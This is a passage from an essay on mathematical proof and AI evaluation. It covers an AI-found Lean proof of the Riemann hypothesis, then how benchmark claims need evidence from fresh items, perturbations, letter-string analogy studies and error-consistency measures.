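For most of history, hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding the ideas behind it, so mathematicians had little reason to separate truth from understanding. A proof was good evidence of understanding, much as a medical student's exam result is good evidence of skills the exam doesn't test. Tao similarly notes that solving problems used to go along with developing techniques, training students and understanding the subject, so mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a measure of the rest. He expects AI to break that connection.

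Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think the meaning of "proof" itself is in question. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs have to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. A proof is special because a reader can, in principle, go through it alone and see that the conclusion follows, without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who hears that Lean has accepted 17 million lines learns that the theorem is true, but not why.

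The point about trust is weaker than the point about insight. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, and a sceptic can write a new checker, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the result. Mathematicians also rely on one another's theorems in fields they don't know, as De Toffoli and Duede accept. Duede and Davey argued in an earlier paper, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, that opaque AI systems create obstacles to mathematical knowledge, but that adding a proof checker that automates human checking methods can overcome them.

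Refusing to call the Lean code a proof would also be awkward. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have shown hundreds of other statements to be true if the hypothesis is. Those statements are now established too, and people can use them without understanding Alpöge's argument. If a proof must be intelligible, mathematicians will need another word for what established them. The disagreement is partly about whether proving is an outcome-defined or a process-defined construct, which a checker can't settle.

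Tao's position is easier to defend because he doesn't deny that such a result is verified. In his essay, written three months before the Riemann proof, he calls a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even if a computer has checked it. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result until they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Finding and verifying a proof are the first two of his five stages. Authors must then explain it clearly, other mathematicians must absorb it, and eventually someone must work it into the standard theory of the subject. He wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for these later stages.

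He warns that a polished explanation isn't always enough. Human authors tend to leave signs that they found a step hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs may present hard and easy steps in the same smooth style.

Others reply that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and that correctness is worth having on its own. Hales, whose Kepler proof took referees four years, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is mathematics' "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". He would presumably count a verified theorem as a gain even before anyone can explain it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) records two similar reactions to an earlier AI proof. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind said that anyone who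 values mathematical truth independently of our ability to understand it should welcome such results. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician, held that understanding will still come, but after the proof instead of before it.

Armstrong expected mathematicians to need only some weeks for that earlier proof. The Riemann proof will probably take longer, but mathematicians have an advantage over the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess, because every step is written down. Each time someone finds a readable proof of one of Rubinstein's thirteen statements, people will be able to follow a little more of the argument without the Lean code.

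## What evidence about the solving process must show under each answer

A proof checker examines every step of a proof, so nobody needs to know how the author found it. Most tests cover only some of the questions a system could face, so examiners have to infer how it would do on the rest. How much they need to learn about its solving process depends on which of the three views they hold.

Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof. In 1904 a group of German experts concluded that Hans could do arithmetic, since he answered even when his trainer was away. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had found that Hans could answer only if the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner's face. People's expressions changed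 slightly when Hans had tapped enough times, and he stopped when he saw the change.

Someone who holds the outcome view could have asked Hans hundreds of new sums and found nothing wrong, as long as they knew the answers themselves. They could then conclude only that Hans gives right answers to people who know them. On the generality view, Pfungst's experiment refutes the claim that Hans could add, because a sum is the same whoever asks it. On the human-likeness view, learning that Hans was watching faces would have been enough to refute that claim, even if he had never failed.

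### Fresh items

The outcome view requires evidence that a system succeeds on fresh items, meaning new items of the kind the claim covers. Suppose an examiner draws 300 of them at random, and the system's true failure rate is p. The chance that it gets through all 300 without a failure is

(1 − p)^300

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 items is about 4.9%. An examiner who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 items without a failure.

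The limit holds only for the kind of item the examiner drew, under the conditions of the test. For Hans, it would have covered only sums posed by people who knew the answers. It also does not identify which items make up the remaining 1%.

Too many failures on fresh items would refute the interpretation. For example, ten failures in 300 would count heavily against a claim of 99% reliability, because a system that reliable would fail ten or more items in only about one in a thousand such tests. How the system reached its answers is irrelevant, even if it used a table. Evidence about the process still helps to check that the items were fresh, since a model that can complete a question from its first few words has probably seen it before.

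### Changed items, attacks and mechanisms

The generality view requires success across the construct's whole range, which may include items unlike any the examiner sampled. One way to look for failures is to change something that should make no difference.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network to follow instructions in small invented languages, and reported that it could handle new combinations of familiar words. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes further tests of the same network. The network had correctly handled an instruction with the pattern "x surround y after z thrice", but in many of the languages it failed when different words filled the same pattern. A person who understood "surround", "after" and "thrice" would presumably have handled both versions.

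Changed items can also distinguish systems with equal scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions with typing errors. When the errors imitated keyboard slips, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 percentage points with its reasoning mode on and about 9 with it off, although its accuracy on clean questions was nearly the same in both modes. Whether this counts against its reasoning depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Someone who wants a model to answer hurried messages from the public should include questions with typing errors, while someone studying logic might consider them a test of reading.

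Changes chosen by an examiner can miss a failure that a determined opponent would find, as the ring attack on KataGo showed. The generality view therefore also needs evidence from people or programs trying to make the system fail. If they find no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried.

No search can cover every item, so the strongest case for generality includes a mechanism that explains why the strategy should keep working. Beyond describing a plausible mechanism, researchers have to show that the system's success depends on it, for example by removing it, and that it would also give right answers on items nobody has tried. Nanda and colleagues came close to this with the network that adds on circles, though only for the one modulus it can handle.

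If the system regularly failed on a recognisable class of items within the range, that would refute the claim of generality, even if such items are rare in ordinary use. A few scattered errors would not refute it, since people who can add also make mistakes. The claim does not depend on whether anyone else uses the same method.

### The dispute over letter-string analogies

A failure on changed items is hard to interpret when the change adds a new difficulty. Researchers have argued about this since 2023 using simple letter puzzles, such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" Most people answer i j k m.

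The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such letter-string analogies to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West challenged this conclusion in *Response* (2023), using an alphabet in random order and steps of two letters instead of one.

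In a larger test, Lewis and Mitchell (2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*) moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the models' fell sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, where people did badly too.

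Lewis and Mitchell argued that a system with a robust capacity for analogy would not do so much worse when only the alphabet changed. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already responded to Hodel and West, and to an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that problems like these also require counting. To see that one letter is two places after another in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out their positions, and language models of that time were bad at counting.

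Millière and Rathkopf call this kind of difficulty an auxiliary demand, a task requirement that lowers performance but isn't part of the ability being tested. People face the same demand, but they can look back at the printed alphabet as often as they like.

Webb and colleagues tested their explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run programs. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m. GPT-4 used a program to find that v was at position 15 in the shuffled alphabet and m at position 17. It concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, and correctly changed k w b f to k w b t. With programs, it got 70 of 120 problems right, about as well as people did.

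GPT-4's mistakes gave more specific support for the counting explanation. In ten of the problems, it had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. It got nine wrong because it assumed a step of one instead of using a program to measure the step. In the tenth, it measured the step and got the right answer.

The main comparison is less clear because Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer in the version without programs, but let it reason at length in the version with them. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in each new alphabet. Many of the problems require little more than that, although finding and applying several such relations at once may be harder than answering one direct question.

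Counting along an alphabet doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, which came from grids of digits with a missing entry for the solver to work out. The original problems always left the bottom-right cell blank. One variant allowed the blank in any cell, and another replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
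| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the blank moved, even though it correctly located the blank in all nine checks. It may have had more practice continuing patterns than filling gaps in them, and a defender could call that another auxiliary demand. But if someone can propose a new demand after every failure, no failure will ever count against the model.

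Two experiments could test such a defence. Examiners can present the suspected demand without the analogy, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they asked for the next letter. They can also keep the analogy and remove the demand, for example by printing each letter's position beside it in the shuffled alphabets and changing nothing else. If GPT-4 then did as well as it does with the normal alphabet, counting would be the likely obstacle. If it still did badly, the problem would probably be how it handles the analogy.

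Millière and Rathkopf's criterion depends on a system's internal workings. They call a demand auxiliary if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. Researchers have begun to look for those parts in small models solving letter-string analogies with the normal alphabet (*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, 2026). They copy internal activity from a problem with one rule into a problem with another, and measure how far the answer shifts towards the first rule. They use only problems that the models had answered correctly, so the experiment concerns the causes of success, and applying the criterion would require the same work on failures.

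The paper's accuracy figures locate one difficulty. When the rule was to move the first letter back one place in the alphabet and keep the last letter, the model Gemma, given two worked examples, got the last letter right every time but the first letter only 23.6% of the time. It clearly identified which letter to keep. It may have failed to infer the rule for the first letter, or inferred it but failed to produce the preceding letter.

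Poor counting is a much weaker explanation for failures by current models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models together got 80.3% of answers right on a letter-counting task without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. The task had only five items, and counting letters isn't quite the same as finding positions in a shuffled alphabet. But if models that count this well still struggled with shuffled alphabets, their defenders would need a different explanation.

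The three views also have different implications for GPT-4's use of programs. On the outcome view, GPT-4 with programs and GPT-4 without them are different systems with separate scores. On the generality view, using a program to count is acceptable if the rest of the method works for any alphabet. On the human-likeness view, it matters that people don't solve the problems this way. Webb and colleagues concede this but argue that GPT-4's errors were human-like.

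For example, one problem changed x k l y w to x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits. The two rules give different answers for the next string. When GPT-4 could use programs, 23 of its 50 errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule of this kind. In Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study, 39% of people's errors did, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) notes that this was people's most common type of error.

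With only 50 errors, the true figure for GPT-4 could easily be from about 33% to 60%. Similar percentages also don't show that GPT-4 and people got the same problems wrong.

### Matching errors

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency, a measure of how much more often two test-takers both get an item right or both get it wrong than expected from their scores alone.

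Suppose a person gets 80% of the items right and a model gets 90%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so their expected agreement is 0.74. Error consistency, written κ, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the results on 100 items are as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
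|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 |

The model and the person agree on 80 items, so κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Unrelated errors would give a κ of 0, and a κ of 1 means that the two are right and wrong on exactly the same items. The person also missed five of the ten items the model got wrong, compared with the two expected by chance.

Even if all ten of the model's errors had been on items that the person missed, κ would have been only 0.62, because the person made ten more errors that the model did not. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a difference in accuracy always limits κ. A model can therefore look less human just because it makes fewer mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) adds that a bias towards certain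 answers also affects κ, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the model processes the items differently.

The measure is uninformative when either test-taker has a perfect score, because κ is 0 if only one does and undefined if both do. As models approach 100% on a test, defenders of the human-likeness view lose this kind of evidence and have to use harder items or other measures, such as response times.

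Comparing models with people also takes a lot of data. When Klein and colleagues ran simulations with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap earlier researchers had reported between people and machines. Klein's team recommends at least 1,000 items per test-taker, with accuracy near 75%. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people, they still found a gap between people and machines, but they could not reliably rank models with similar scores from the data.

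Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Consistent errors are not sufficient because different methods can have identical results, as with the three adding systems. But errors have to match only when the strategy itself produces them. Two students who both add by carrying digits may each make occasional careless slips on different sums, and κ for those sums would be close to 0. A good target for a model is therefore the consistency between two people on the same items, which is usually well below 1.

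Few vision models reach that target. In the 2020 study, the errors of standard image networks matched people's errors little more than chance would predict, while the networks' errors matched one another more closely than people's did. Newer models in *LAION-C* (2025) had values between 0.15 and 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the people's consistency with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but the test used only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the exact ranking means little. Athreya and Malladi also say that such agreement doesn't imply a human-like mechanism.

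Evidence about strategies can be more direct. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles, which need an inventive reading, with questions that look like riddles but have a plain literal answer. People reasoned inventively on 63.3% of the genuine riddles and 11.6% of the imitations. The models changed their approach much less between the two and preferred inventive reasoning overall. They typically erred by looking for a trick where there wasn't one, whereas people tended to take real riddles too literally. Sorting ConceptARC rules into intended and unintended ones provides the same general type of evidence.

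All such comparisons need data from people, which a benchmark's official answers can't replace. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks of social judgement and common sense. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scored 100% on that test would answer quite differently from most people.

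Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, doing as well as people, from human-like performance, making similar errors and showing similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers. They recommend testing for human-like performance on subjective questions, such as whether a joke is funny. They say copying human errors may be counterproductive for tasks like proving theorems.

On the human-likeness view, a score interpretation fails if the model reliably makes different errors from people or uses a different strategy, even if it is more accurate. A close match with how people solve the items would be useful because examiners could reuse keystone questions designed for people. But it would not show that the model's strategy is general, since people use shortcuts too.

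### Fitting the evidence to the claim

One benchmark can support several claims, and each needs different evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The narrowest claim is that a model can answer questions like those in GPQA. This requires that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result hold in the conditions where people will use the model. A second claim is that the score predicts another measurable result, such as accuracy on exams for doctoral students. This requires data showing that models with higher GPQA scores also do better on those exams. A reliable prediction can be useful even when nobody agrees on what underlying ability GPQA measures.

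The claim that a model has general reasoning ability needs much more evidence. Models' GPQA scores should correlate with their scores on other reasoning tests. Researchers also have to rule out that the scores mainly reflect memorised science, and show that the questions sample the different parts of reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues would require stronger evidence where mistakes could do serious harm, so a claim about reasoning in medical triage would need more than the same claim about puzzle games.

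Their proposal agrees with the outcome view for narrow claims and with the generality view for broad ones. It requires human-like processing only if the claim mentions such processing. None of their five main kinds of validity is specifically about how a test-taker reaches its answers, although evidence about how it does so would help separate reasoning from memory.

Freiesleben thinks researchers should first say what they mean by reasoning. He would define it by its relations to other abilities, because he finds the alternatives unsuitable for language models. On Borsboom's account, a model's reasoning ability would have to exist inside it and cause its scores, but researchers studying models' internal mechanisms have so far mostly explained much narrower abilities, such as addition. Messick and Kane give detailed advice on justifying conclusions from a score, but say less about what a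 construct such as reasoning is.

In Freiesleben's method, researchers first write down which tasks make up reasoning and how it should relate to other abilities. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They then build and validate a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score. Next, they check whether the scores of many models show the expected relations. If not, they revise either the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first because methods for designing them are still immature. Running one model on dozens of benchmarks is much easier than getting one person to take dozens of tests.

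This method is mainly useful for the generality view, since it tests whether a score predicts performance elsewhere. Two models could fit the same network of relations while working in completely different ways. Because the method starts from the human network, it also shows whether a model's strengths and weaknesses go together as they do in people. Webb and colleagues see no particular reason why abilities that go together in people, such as counting and analogy, should do so in models.

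Mitchell's six principles are advice for designing experiments. She urges researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test other explanations for a success, and vary the items. She also advises them to be curious about mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and study failures and publish negative results.

Testing other explanations and varying the items matter mostly for the generality view. Studying mechanisms and failures matters for both that view and the human-likeness view, because researchers can use a model's errors to find where its strategy fails and to check whether people make the same errors. Distinguishing performance from competence helps avoid marking a model down for failing at a part of the task unrelated to the ability being tested. Someone who holds the outcome view needs few of these principles, but would still want varied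 items if the claim covers them.

Mitchell's example of testing other explanations comes from research on babies. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies who had watched a puppet struggle up a hill preferred the character that helped it to the one that pushed it down. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The original team's leader answered with new experiments, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI research, though the letter-string dispute is one.

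Outsiders can join such an exchange only if they can see how a model answered each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark results should always include these answers, because an average can't reveal faulty items, leaked answers or a shortcut. The researchers have collected more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Calculating error consistency between models and people requires item-by-item answers from both.
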